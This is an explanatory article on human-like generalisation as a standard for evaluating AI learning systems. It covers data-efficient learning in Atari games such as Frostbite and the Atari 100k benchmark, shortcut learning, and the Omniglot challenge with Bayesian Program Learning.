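# Human-like generalisation as a standard for evaluating learning systems

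## What is human-like generalisation, and why was it proposed as a standard?

Human-like generalisation means extending what one has learned in the ways that people do, and from about as much data as people need. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is a standard for judging learning systems, which are programs that improve with experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) proposed the standard. Four cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard wrote the paper, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the final version in 2017 with 27 commentaries. The paper called for more than human-level performance, which a system reaches when its score on a task equals a person's, regardless of how it achieved that score.

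*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, *Science*, December 2015) gives the example of a person who sees an unfamiliar kind of two-wheeled vehicle once. That can be enough for the person to recognise other vehicles of that kind, sketch another one, pick out its parts and imagine a new vehicle that uses some of them. An image classifier trained on a thousand labelled photographs of the same vehicle might recognise it in new photographs as reliably as the person does, and so get the same score on that test. But the classifier would have needed a thousand examples instead of one, and it could only label the vehicle.

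Experiments support the human half of this comparison, at least for simple shapes. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) showed 17 people eight invented outlines, one at a time, and asked them to draw twelve new objects in the same category as each. Fifteen other people then matched a sample of the drawings to the eight originals and were right 86% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When judges compared a drawing with a deliberate copy of the original, they identified the copy in 95% of trials, so the participants had not simply traced the outline with small changes. People can therefore form a category from a single example and draw new members that other people recognise as belonging to it.

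### Basic concepts

Generalisation is the use of what a system learned from some cases on cases, tasks or goals that it did not meet in training. A system learns from examples called training data, and developers then measure it on fresh examples called test data. They keep the two separate because a system could memorise every training photograph, score perfectly on all of them and fail on the next one.

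Statistical machine learning usually assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Roughly, this means that both are drawn independently from one source, so whatever is common in the training data is also common in the test data. For the vehicle classifier, the assumption would hold if the developers collected all their photographs in the same way and split them at random. The assumption makes mathematical guarantees possible. For example, the "probably approximately correct" framework gives conditions under which a model built from a random sample can be expected to make few errors on new data from the same distribution. Generalisation beyond that distribution is harder. If the test images are pencil sketches, or photographs from a country where the vehicle looks different, the theory is of little help. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation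 Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantees exist for the general case.

Problems "beyond the distribution" can be close to the training data or far from it. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) describes five tests at increasing distance from a training problem. The first repeats the problem exactly and so measures recall. The second changes only the format in which the solution has to run, and the third also changes the story around the problem. The fourth keeps only the problem's family, and the fifth has no deliberate link to the original. Plotting the pass rate at each step shows how far the learning carries, which a single average would hide.

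Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units, usually in layers, that together turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label. In the standard training method, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct answer and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. This is called deep learning when the network has layers between input and output. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a correct answer. For example, a program playing a video game receives points, and the algorithm adjusts the program's choice of actions to collect more points over the long run.

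A learning curve plots performance against the amount of experience. Such curves tend to rise and then flatten, and the level a system approaches as its curve flattens is its asymptotic performance. One learner can reach in an hour the same level that another reaches in a month, and a test that measures only final performance would give them the same score.

Prior knowledge is what a learner brings to a task, whether built in or learned earlier. Every learner needs some, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that, without it, all statistical methods generalise equally well when averaged over all possible distributions. Ilievski and colleagues attribute much of people's ability to learn from little data to strong common-sense expectations about physics and human behaviour, which come from evolution, experience or both.

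Bayes' rule gives a compact account of how such expectations save data. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, write Ω for a learner's model of its environment and e for what it observes:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω) × P(Ω)

A model's probability after the observations is proportional to how well it predicts them multiplied by how probable it was beforehand. Someone who already expects wheels to roll and handlebars to steer has few plausible accounts of the new vehicle to choose between, and one look may be enough to decide. A learner without these expectations needs data to rule out the alternatives. Ying and colleagues also split Ω into levels, with specific models, such as a mental map of New York City, below more abstract ones, such as a general grasp of physics. A person who moves to another city has to build a new map but can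 still use the same understanding of physics.

### The successes that prompted the proposal

The 2016 article responded to a series of striking results. The main contest in image recognition was held every year and used ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that entrants from 2012 on had about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 images in each. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which a system's five best guesses were all wrong. In 2012 a deep convolutional network, which applies the same trainable filters across the whole image, won with an error of 16.4%, while the best rival team had 26.2%. The winning error in 2014 was 6.7%.

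In early 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), compared with the published figure of 5.1% for a person. They described their result as the first to surpass human-level performance on the challenge, but cautioned that it did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. By 2017 the winning error rate had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest because it had served its purpose (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

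The same pattern appeared in games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a network that learned to control Atari 2600 games from raw pixels. Its 2015 successor, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions from then on. DQN matched or beat human-level performance on 29 of 49 games, after practising each almost 500 times as much as the professional player who set the human benchmark. The developers used the same design for every game but trained a new network each time, and a network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go. Lake and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had in effect learned from at least 100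 million games, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime.

The 2016 article rightly treats these as real advances, but the scores could not show whether the systems had learned what people learn. Ying and colleagues, who include two of the original four authors, made much the same complaint nine years later, arguing that superhuman scores in Atari, Go and StarCraft typically reflect long optimisation within a fixed environment.

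### Two demands

The proposal is one sentence in the article's closing section. Lake and colleagues objected to building systems that recognise characters or play Go as "the end result of an asymptotic process", and asked for two things instead.

The standard has two requirements. First, a system should learn a task from as little training data as people need. This means setting the data budget, the amount of experience a system gets before evaluators measure its performance, at a roughly human level. Second, evaluators should test the system on a range of human-like generalisations beyond the one task it trained for. If it learned to label a type of vehicle, they might also ask it to sketch the vehicle, identify its parts and design new ones. If it learned to play a game, they might give it a different goal.

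People can learn from little data and can also perform many different tasks, so the two abilities are easy to confuse, but a machine can have either one alone. A deep Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same thing, can classify a new handwritten character from one example. The version that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum report made 8.0% errors on a test where people made 4.5%. That is a respectable score from a human-sized amount of data, but its developers had optimised it only for classification. Large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, can converse, write code and solve mathematics problems, but they need far more data. Even GPT-2, an early and small one, had trained on more than a human lifetime's worth, according to *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026).

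| | Handles only the task it trained for | Handles a range of further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **About as much data as people need** | Siamese network: one example of each new character, classification only | A person who has seen the new vehicle once |
| **Far more data than people need** | ImageNet classifier: 732 to 1,300 images per category, labels only | Large language model: more than a lifetime of text, many kinds of task |

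The placings are rough because they depend on which data we count. The Siamese network had already trained on other alphabets, and a language model can learn some new tasks from a few examples in its input, so either could move to a different row. The person also has a lifetime of earlier experience.

Requiring both breadth and a small data budget guards against shortcuts to either one. A developer can stay within a small data budget by writing a specialised program that does one thing. Breadth is easy to achieve if the training data are so large that they already contain the supposedly new tasks, but then success on those tasks is no longer evidence of generalisation. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum give a deeper reason why meeting both requirements is difficult. In learning theory, fitting a more complicated model normally takes more data, yet people seem to learn richer concepts from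 less data.

Ying and colleagues refine this division in a later proposal. They separate rapid learning in a new domain from robust generalisation within it, for instance to altered goals or unfamiliar objects. They also add a third ability, using knowledge from one domain to learn the next one faster.

### Pattern recognition and model building

The two demands come from a view about what learning is. Lake and colleagues contrast two approaches to intelligence. In statistical pattern recognition, prediction comes first, and learning means finding features shared by cases with the same label, or the same value in a game, across a large and varied set of training data. In model building, learning means constructing an account of how some part of the world works, which the learner can use to explain what it sees, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan.

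Pattern recognition applied to the vehicle picks out the shapes and textures that tend to go with the label. A model would represent the wheels, the frame and a rider who steers, along with some idea of how each affects the others. The learner could use it to answer questions that no training example covered, such as what happens if one wheel comes off. Model building was expected to help with both demands because much of the model consists of parts and principles the learner already has, so a new case requires little data, and because the finished model is not tied to any one task.

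They named several ingredients that they thought such learning needs. Two of them, a basic grasp of physical objects and an understanding that other people have goals and beliefs, appear in infancy. The rest concern how learning proceeds: by using causal models, by recombining old parts into new concepts (compositionality), and by using experience with earlier tasks to learn later ones faster (learning to learn).

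The authors did not reject neural networks. They expected future networks to acquire some of these ingredients, by design or through training, and argued that fast pattern recognition could make inferences that would be slow to work out from a model each time. They also considered whether much bigger data sets, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough without any special ingredients. They thought this was worth exploring but were not sure it was realistic.

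The standard is separate from this theory of how to meet it. Its two demands concern what a system can do after a given amount of experience, regardless of how it works internally. If a plain network with enough general training met both, it would pass, and the claim that machines need the listed ingredients built in would look weaker.

Tenenbaum still makes a similar distinction, now between "growing up" and "scaling up". In growing up, a system starts with a capacity for modelling the world and acquires language later, as children do. In scaling up, developers start with a simple mechanism for predicting patterns and add data and computing power. As evidence that scaling produces uneven abilities, Tenenbaum cites OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 had a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students but got less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. The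 example is a year old, and newer models may well have closed that gap. It still shows why a model's high score on a hard test is weak evidence that it will do well on an easier one, even though the same inference would usually be safe for a person.

### The limit the authors set

Lake and colleagues limited their argument at the outset to AI that tries to emulate human cognition or takes inspiration from it. Many researchers do neither, and Lake and colleagues called that approach perfectly reasonable and said their article had little bearing on it. In a footnote, they quoted the standard comparison from a well-known AI textbook, that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

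"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2016) made a practical case for studying people. People were still better than machines at many things, including learning concepts, understanding scenes and acquiring language. The paper argued that engineers could expect to gain from working out how people do these things for as long as natural intelligence remained the best example available. The argument therefore depends on the state of the technology. The paper did not try to settle the dispute over whether a developer who wants only a reliable tool has any reason to care how human-like its generalisation is.

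## How does learning from few data differ from reaching a high final score?

Learning from few data means improving quickly early in training, whereas a high final score depends on performance at the end. Lake and colleagues illustrated the difference with Frostbite, a 1983 game for the Atari 2600. The player must build an igloo and enter it before time runs out. Jumping onto a white ice floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, after which it is no longer useful. The floes drift left or right in rows. Fish earn extra points, while water, geese and bears are fatal. Doing well requires planning several jumps ahead, and DQN played the game poorly.

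### The Frostbite comparison

DQN trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite. At 60 frames per second, that is about 924 hours, or 38 days of continuous play, and the training procedure also replayed each frame about eight more times. In a controlled test, DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice.

A later variant that chose more carefully which past experience to replay reached 83% of the professional's score, and another that also shared its parameters more efficiently reached 96%. Going by final scores, the gap had almost closed by the time the 2016 article appeared. But the first of these variants learned slowly. After two hours, the same amount of practice the professional had, it scored below 3.5%, barely better than random play at about 1.5%. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

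Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of the paper's authors, also tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 points after roughly five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after at most twenty. The professional's average was 4,335. This is weak evidence, and the paper calls the experiments informal. Both players had a stake in the result, and their scores came from single sessions, while the professional's was an average over 30. They had also watched an expert, which DQN had not. Their scores show that a person can learn Frostbite this fast, but not how many people would.

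### The human-normalised score

The percentages above are simple ratios, so they give some credit for random play. Most Atari research uses the human-normalised score instead:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Human-normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human benchmark at 100%. In Frostbite, random play earns 66.4 points and the professional earns 4,335. A network with 3.5% of the professional's points has about 152, so its human-normalised score is (152 − 66.4) / (4,335 − 66.4), or 2%. Subtracting the random-play score matters most for weak players. A network with 83% of the professional's points still scores 83% after normalising and rounding.

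*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the human and random scores in this formula are fixed reference values from the original DQN work, and that the human scores come from professional play. Top players score far higher. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent called LBC, which averages more than 11,000% on the human-normalised score but only 77% on a capped scale that uses human world records as its reference. "Human-level" on Atari therefore means about as good as a professional tester with two hours of practice. This is a modest standard for final skill, but a useful one for learning speed because the tester's practice time is known.

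### Measuring learning speed

Researchers can measure learning speed in three ways. They can fix the data budget and compare scores at the end of it, which is how *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measures sample efficiency. They can instead fix a score and count how much data each system needs to reach it. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that its system, BBF, reached human level across 26 games with about a fifth of the data that its predecessor, SR-SPR, needed. ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, similarly counts actions. Finally, researchers can measure the area under the learning curve. Dividing this area by the length of the budget gives the average score during learning, which rewards early progress that a test at the end would miss.

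All three depend on where the researcher draws the line. Take two invented learners whose scores after t hours follow the curve

s(t) = c × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where c is the asymptotic performance and τ sets how long the learner takes to approach it. Learner A is quick but limited, with c = 80% and τ = 2 hours. Learner B is slow but ends up much better, with c = 150% and τ = 50 hours.

| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
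|---|---|---|
| Score after 2 hours | 51% | 6% |
| Score after 200 hours | 80% | 147% |
| Time to reach 50% | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Time to reach 100% | never | 55 hours |
| Average score over the first 10 hours | 64% | 14% |
| Average score over the first 200 hours | 79% | 113% |

Either learner can rank first on either measure, depending on how much experience they have had. B's score overtakes A's after about 38 hours, but its average score does not do so until about 85 hours, because its low early scores pull the average down. A ranking of learners therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of experience at which it holds.

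A change to a learning system can raise its later scores without speeding up its early learning. Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, extra input that marked where the objects in Frostbite were. One version received a separate map for each of eight types of object. After 24 hours of play it averaged 2,352 points, no better than the 2,443 of ordinary Rainbow. After seven days it scored 14,277 points, compared with 9,748 for ordinary Rainbow.

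Another version received a single map that combined all the moving objects. It led clearly after the first day, with 4,426 points, but by the third day the version with separate maps was slightly ahead. The final difference is within the margin of error, so the reliable finding is that the large early lead disappeared. Davidson and Lake concluded that object representations alone would not close the gap with human learning.

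There is also a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off. To estimate how good a move is, programs like DQN add up the rewards that followed over the next n steps, then add their current estimate of the rewards after that. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result from 2000 which shows that a large n makes learning converge faster but leaves a larger final error, while a small n does the opposite. Fixing n in advance therefore means accepting either slower learning or a larger final error.

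### How fast people learn Atari games

*Human Learning in Atari* (2017) provided better evidence about people a year after the Frostbite comparison. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited participants online and assigned each one a game they had not played before. Frostbite had 71 players, Venture had 18, and Amidar and Stargunner had 19 each. The researchers chose Frostbite and Venture because people beat a leading DQN variant at them even after its full training, and Amidar and Stargunner because the network beat people. They told participants which keys to use and left them to work out the rest in at least 15 minutes of play. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2, depending on their scores.

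People were better than random within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the network's scores after 46 and 115 hours in all four games. They reached the professional's level within 15 minutes in three of the games and were approaching it in Amidar. These results are much stronger evidence than two authors' scores, and they include games that favour the machine. The comparison still somewhat favours people, because the human curves show each participant's best score so far, which one lucky game can raise permanently, while the professional's benchmark is an average over many games.

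Tsividis and colleagues also used Frostbite to study why people learn so quickly, testing separate groups of 63 to 72 players. One group played a version in which animals such as birds and fish were blurred into generic blobs. They averaged 417 points in their first game, against 356 for people who played the normal version, a difference that was not significant. Knowing what birds and fish are like apparently gave beginners little help. However, the water, ice floes and igloo were still recognisable, and the experiment did not address the wider objection that people come to the game with years of experience.

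Information about how the game works helped a lot. People who first read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, and people who watched someone else play for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Players without this information needed about five minutes to make a similar gain. People who watched a good player could have copied the moves, but the manual contained no moves to copy, so the researchers took this as a hint that people use such information to build a model of the game and then plan with it. Some of them developed this explanation in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021).

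### Agent57 and very long training

After 2016, some Atari researchers focused on final scores and others on learning speed. Those focused on scores reached their goal with *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind system that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set.

Earlier systems had high average scores but failed almost completely on a few games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of actions before the first reward. In Skiing, the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which turn caused it. Agent57 dealt with both problems by learning 32 ways of playing at once. Some seek out new situations, others go for points, and they differ in how far ahead they count rewards. A controller learned which one to use in each game and at each stage of training.

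To show the improvement, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues capped each game's score at 100% and counted anything below zero as zero. The earlier system MuZero had a higher uncapped average than Agent57, at 5,662% to 4,766%. But much of MuZero's average came from very high scores in a few games, such as 27,469% in Beam Rider, while in Venture it did no better than random. With the cap, MuZero averaged 90% and Agent57 100%.

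Agent57 needed far more practice than the person it had to beat, who had practised for two hours. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, which is more than two and a half years of non-stop play at 60 frames per second. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Its developers named data efficiency as an area for future work to improve.

### Two hours of play: Atari 100k

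The second effort had begun a year earlier, with *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). It introduced SimPLe, a system that learns to predict what the screen will show after each action and then practises using those predictions. It also limited training data to 100,000 steps per game, a test now known as Atari 100k. Each step lasts four frames, so an agent gets 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. The usual version has 26 games, and the agent learns each one from scratch.

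SimPLe beat two standard methods even when they had twice as much data, but it was far below human level. The table compares it with three later systems. The figures come from comparisons published by Schwarzer and colleagues and in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns are derived from the systems' scores for individual games.

| System | Mean | Median | Games above human, of 26 | Frostbite |
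|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% | 2 | 4% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | 14 | 5% |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 12 | 54% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | 15 | 25% |

In 2021, five years after the Frostbite comparison, EfficientZero became the first system to pass the human benchmark on both the mean and the median with this budget. DQN had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games, but with 500 times as much data. On average, then, machines can now learn these games from about as much play as the professional had, without any pretraining. Neural networks therefore do not always need the hundreds of hours reported in 2016.

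Frostbite has been harder. EfficientZero got only 5% of the way from random play to the professional's score. SR-SPR got 59% of the way, the best Frostbite result in the comparison by Schwarzer and colleagues. That is far above the 2% of 2016, but many of the people in the 2017 experiment did better in 15 minutes.

The average can hide such failures because a few easy games dominate it. EfficientZero scored 414 points in Breakout, where the human benchmark is 30.5, and this game alone accounts for about 55 of the 194 percentage points in its mean. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. BBF scores 1.045 on it and EfficientZero 1.020, so both are just above human level. The optimality gap measures only how far a system falls short of 100%, so a system that matched the benchmark in every game would have a gap of zero. BBF's gap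 was 0.344, the lowest in the comparison.

Newer systems have not clearly beaten the record. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. Much of the work that year was on agents that learn a model of the game but do not search through possible moves before they act, so they need less computation to run. The best of these had mean scores of 162% in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), 157% in *DyMoDreamer* (2025) and 164.5% in *Simulus* (2025). The first two papers also reported medians of 77% and 71%, so their agents were still below human level on the typical game.

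In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox improved a less compute-intensive setting of BBF by training five networks and averaging their estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, still below the 1.045 of the original BBF, a single network that gets four times as many updates per step of play. On Frostbite their version scored lower than BBF, but the results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be chance.

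### What made the fast learners fast

EfficientZero is based on MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves. With only two hours of data, MuZero had a median score of 23%. Ye and colleagues attributed this score to three problems and changed the algorithm to address each one.

EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero gave the model more to learn from. MuZero's model learned only from rewards, estimates of future reward and the choice of moves, which provide very little information per step. EfficientZero also compares its internal prediction of the next situation with its internal description of the screen that follows, which involves at least several hundred numbers at every step, including steps with no reward. Without this comparison, the mean score fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%.

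The second change made rewards easier to predict. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which a player will lose the point, but easy to see that a player who does not move will lose it soon. The third change was to use fewer of the recorded rewards from older games and estimate the rest with the current model. A program with little data has to keep learning from games it played when it was much worse, and what happened next in those games is a poor guide to what would happen now.

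Some of these changes would not help a system with plenty of data. Ye and colleagues found that predicting total rewards helped mainly early in learning, and that the correction for old data was unnecessary when data were abundant. So research on learning from few data can lead to different methods and different rankings from research on reaching a high final score.

BBF gets similar results without planning its moves. It has an extra training task, predicting its own internal description of future situations, which is very close to EfficientZero's most important change. It also learns much more from each step of play. It updates its network eight times per step, 32 times as often as DQN, which updates once every four steps. Reusing the same data this often would normally make a network overfit, or learn the peculiarities of its early experience too well. BBF counters this by partly resetting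 the network at regular intervals and keeping its connection strengths small. After each reset, it also reduces n, the number of real rewards it adds up, from 10 to 3, because a large n speeds up early learning but a small one gives better final results.

These safeguards allowed BBF to use a much larger network than DQN's. But when Feigenbaum and colleagues made the network about five times larger without other changes, BBF's interquartile mean fell from 0.84 to 0.72.

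Much of the saving in data comes from using more computation. BBF takes about ten hours on half of a high-end graphics processor to learn from less than two hours of play. The five-network version takes about eight times as much computation as the single network. This is worthwhile where data are hard to collect, as in robotics or medicine, and the test deliberately counts only data. But it means that learning from a human-sized amount of data is not evidence that a system learns in a human way. EfficientZero's success fits the view that models help a learner get by on little data, but BBF's success is harder to reconcile with that view because it does about as well without planning.

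### What a good Atari 100k score leaves untested

The 26 games are a favourable selection because, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note, they do not require advanced exploration or memory. Researchers may also have spent years tuning their methods to these particular games, in which case the real data budget would be much larger than two hours. Schwarzer and colleagues checked this by running BBF on 29 other games, which were significantly harder. BBF's design choices generally helped even more there, and it roughly matched DQN on both sets with about one five-hundredth of the data. This is good evidence against overfitting to the benchmark, at least for BBF.

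Even within the selection, some games defeat most systems because rewards are rare. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. An untrained system that presses buttons at random will almost certainly never score within the budget, as *DyMoDreamer* explains, so it has nothing to learn from. EfficientZero V2 scored 0, while the human benchmark is about 30. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an average of 13 for the general-purpose learner of the same name, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25. In Private Eye, the professional scored 69,571 and EfficientZero V2 about 100. People can often guess a game's goal from the screen, whereas these systems must first find a reward by chance.

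A single test after two hours also misses the period when people are furthest ahead. The participants in the 2017 experiment made most of their progress in the first 15 minutes, or about 13,500 steps. An agent could learn almost nothing in that time and still get an excellent Atari 100k score. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest also comparing systems after 20,000 or 50,000 steps, which take about 22 and 56 minutes. At 50,000 steps, a version of BBF that used less compute was already ahead of many recent systems that had used the full 100,000. Comparing the whole learning curves of people and machines on the same games, from the first minute onwards, would be better still.

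A good score also reveals little about what the agent has learned. As the title *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* indicates, an agent can play well even though its model of the game is poor. Atari 100k also covers only the first of the two demands from 2016, because each agent practises one game with the single goal of scoring as many points as possible, and is then tested on the same game with the same goal.

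## Why test several abilities learned from the same examples?

A good score on one task shows that a system has some way of doing that task, but there are usually many ways, and some are useless for anything else. Evaluators can rule out more of these by testing several abilities that the system learned from the same examples. This is the reasoning behind the second demand of the 2016 proposal.

### Shortcuts

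*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

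The network could have passed the first test with any of three rules: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, which worked because the moons were smaller than the stars. People would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured that rule over the other two. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on different data that the intended rule could handle.

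Shortcuts also occur in practice. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. According to Geirhos and colleagues, collecting more data rarely solves the problem because large data sets tend to contain the same coincidences. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so a network can keep using grass to detect cows however many photographs it gets. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score.

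Evaluators can expose a shortcut by keeping the task and changing the data, for instance by showing a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues mainly recommend this approach. Evaluators can also change the task. In an example from education in the same paper, a student who has memorised a chapter can do well on a multiple-choice exam but will typically do badly on an essay question about the same material.

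### The argument for several tasks

Suppose a system sees one example of an unfamiliar letter and has to find another example among twenty letters. It might succeed by measuring how much the ink in the two examples overlaps, or by counting loops and line ends. If it then has to draw a new example, those counts are not enough, because many different shapes have the same number of loops and ends. A blurred copy of the letter might be enough for a rough drawing, but not for working out which strokes the writer made and in what order. Inventing another letter for the same alphabet also requires some information about which strokes the alphabet's letters share.

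More formally, let R₁ be the set of internal solutions that pass the first task, R₂ the set that pass the second, and so on. A system that uses one solution for five tasks needs one that belongs to all five sets:

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅

Adding a task narrows the set of possible solutions only if some solutions that pass the earlier tasks fail the new one, so five nearly identical tasks would be hardly better than one.

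The argument does not hold if a developer trains five systems, one for each task, and combines them in one package. Each system would need a solution from only one of the sets and could rely on its own shortcut. To prevent this, evaluators have to require a single model that performs all the tasks. What counts as a single model is not always obvious, because the parts of a package can share only some components. Evaluators can reasonably check whether the developers had to train anything new for each task.

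People seem to acquire these abilities together. One look at a new character is enough for all of them, as with the two-wheeled vehicle. In 2016 Lake and colleagues argued that someone who learns a concept gains the abilities beyond recognition without further training.

Behavioural studies suggest that people learn new handwritten characters partly by working out the pen movements that would produce them. This may explain why people can both recognise and draw a character they have just learned, but it applies less well to other things they recognise. Most people can recognise many faces that they could not draw, so the two abilities do not always go together even in people.

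### The Omniglot challenge

The best-known test of this kind uses Omniglot, a data set of handwritten characters that Lake and colleagues released with their 2015 paper in *Science*. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each, and records the pen strokes as well as the finished images. Characters are more complex than the artificial shapes in older psychology experiments, but they are flat and usually separate from their background, so a machine might capture most of the structure that people see in them.

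The challenge is to build a single model that performs five tasks as well as people do:

1. Classification: given one image of a new character, find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.
2. New examples: given one image of a new character, draw it again as another person might.
3. Parsing: divide a new character into pen strokes, in the order in which someone would draw them.
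4. New characters for an alphabet: given a few characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, invent another that could belong to it.
5. New characters without restriction: invent a character from scratch.

Before the test, a model can train on 964 characters from 30 background alphabets, with recordings of how people drew them. The test characters come from other alphabets, and the model receives only their images.

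### How Bayesian Program Learning works

The 2015 paper also introduced Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that attempts all five tasks. BPL represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program is probabilistic, so running it twice gives two slightly different drawings, much as a person's handwritten letters vary each time.

Take an invented character that consists of a vertical line and a hook that branches off halfway down. BPL could build a program for it in four steps:

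1. Choose the number of strokes, here two, and the number of smaller movements in each. A stroke lasts from the moment the pen touches the paper until it lifts, and brief pauses divide it into movements.
2. Pick the movements from a library that BPL has learned from the background alphabets. The choice of each movement depends on the one before it.
3. Set the exact shape and size of each movement.
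4. Decide where each stroke starts. It can start independently of earlier strokes, or at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along one of them. Here the hook starts along the vertical line.

The finished program defines the character. To make an individual drawing, BPL varies the movements and starting points slightly, may stretch or shift the whole character, and works out which pixels the ink would cover. Write ψ for the program, θ for the pen movements in one particular drawing and I for the image. Their joint probability is then

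P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

The first factor measures how plausible the character is, judging by the background alphabets. The second measures how plausible this way of writing it is, and the third measures how well the ink matches the image. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of research on concept learning, points out that the upper level of the model can produce new characters and that, at the lower level, each character's program can produce new examples of it.

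To learn a character, BPL has to work backwards from the image to the program. There are too many possible programs to check them all, so BPL uses fast methods to propose ways of tracing the ink, adjusts the most promising ones and keeps the few with the highest probability.

BPL then uses these programs for the tasks. For classification, it adjusts the details of the first image's programs to redraw each of the 20 candidates. A different character gets a low score because redrawing it would usually require implausibly large changes. To produce a new example, BPL runs the program again with fresh variation. Parsing needs no extra work because the program already lists the strokes in order. To invent a character for an alphabet, BPL finds programs for the sample characters and builds a new program that tends to reuse their strokes. When there is no alphabet to follow, it reuses strokes from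 the background characters. This preference for reusing strokes supplements the basic model, so even BPL does not quite use a single model for every task.

### Classification, and how easier versions hid the gap

Forty people did the classification task, with an average error rate of 4.5%, compared with 95% for random guessing. Their true error rate may be lower, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, which probably means it did about as well as people. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 13.5%.

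Lake and colleagues also tested weakened versions of BPL. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when they allowed it only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they removed what it had learned about how examples of the same character vary.

Many other researchers took up one-shot classification, and some soon reported error rates that looked human-level. But Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) explained in *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report after three years, that most of the new methods had been tested on a different version of the task. The 20 candidates now came from different alphabets, which made them easier to tell apart. The models were also trained on more background alphabets, and researchers had quadrupled the number of background characters by rotating each one in steps of 90 degrees.

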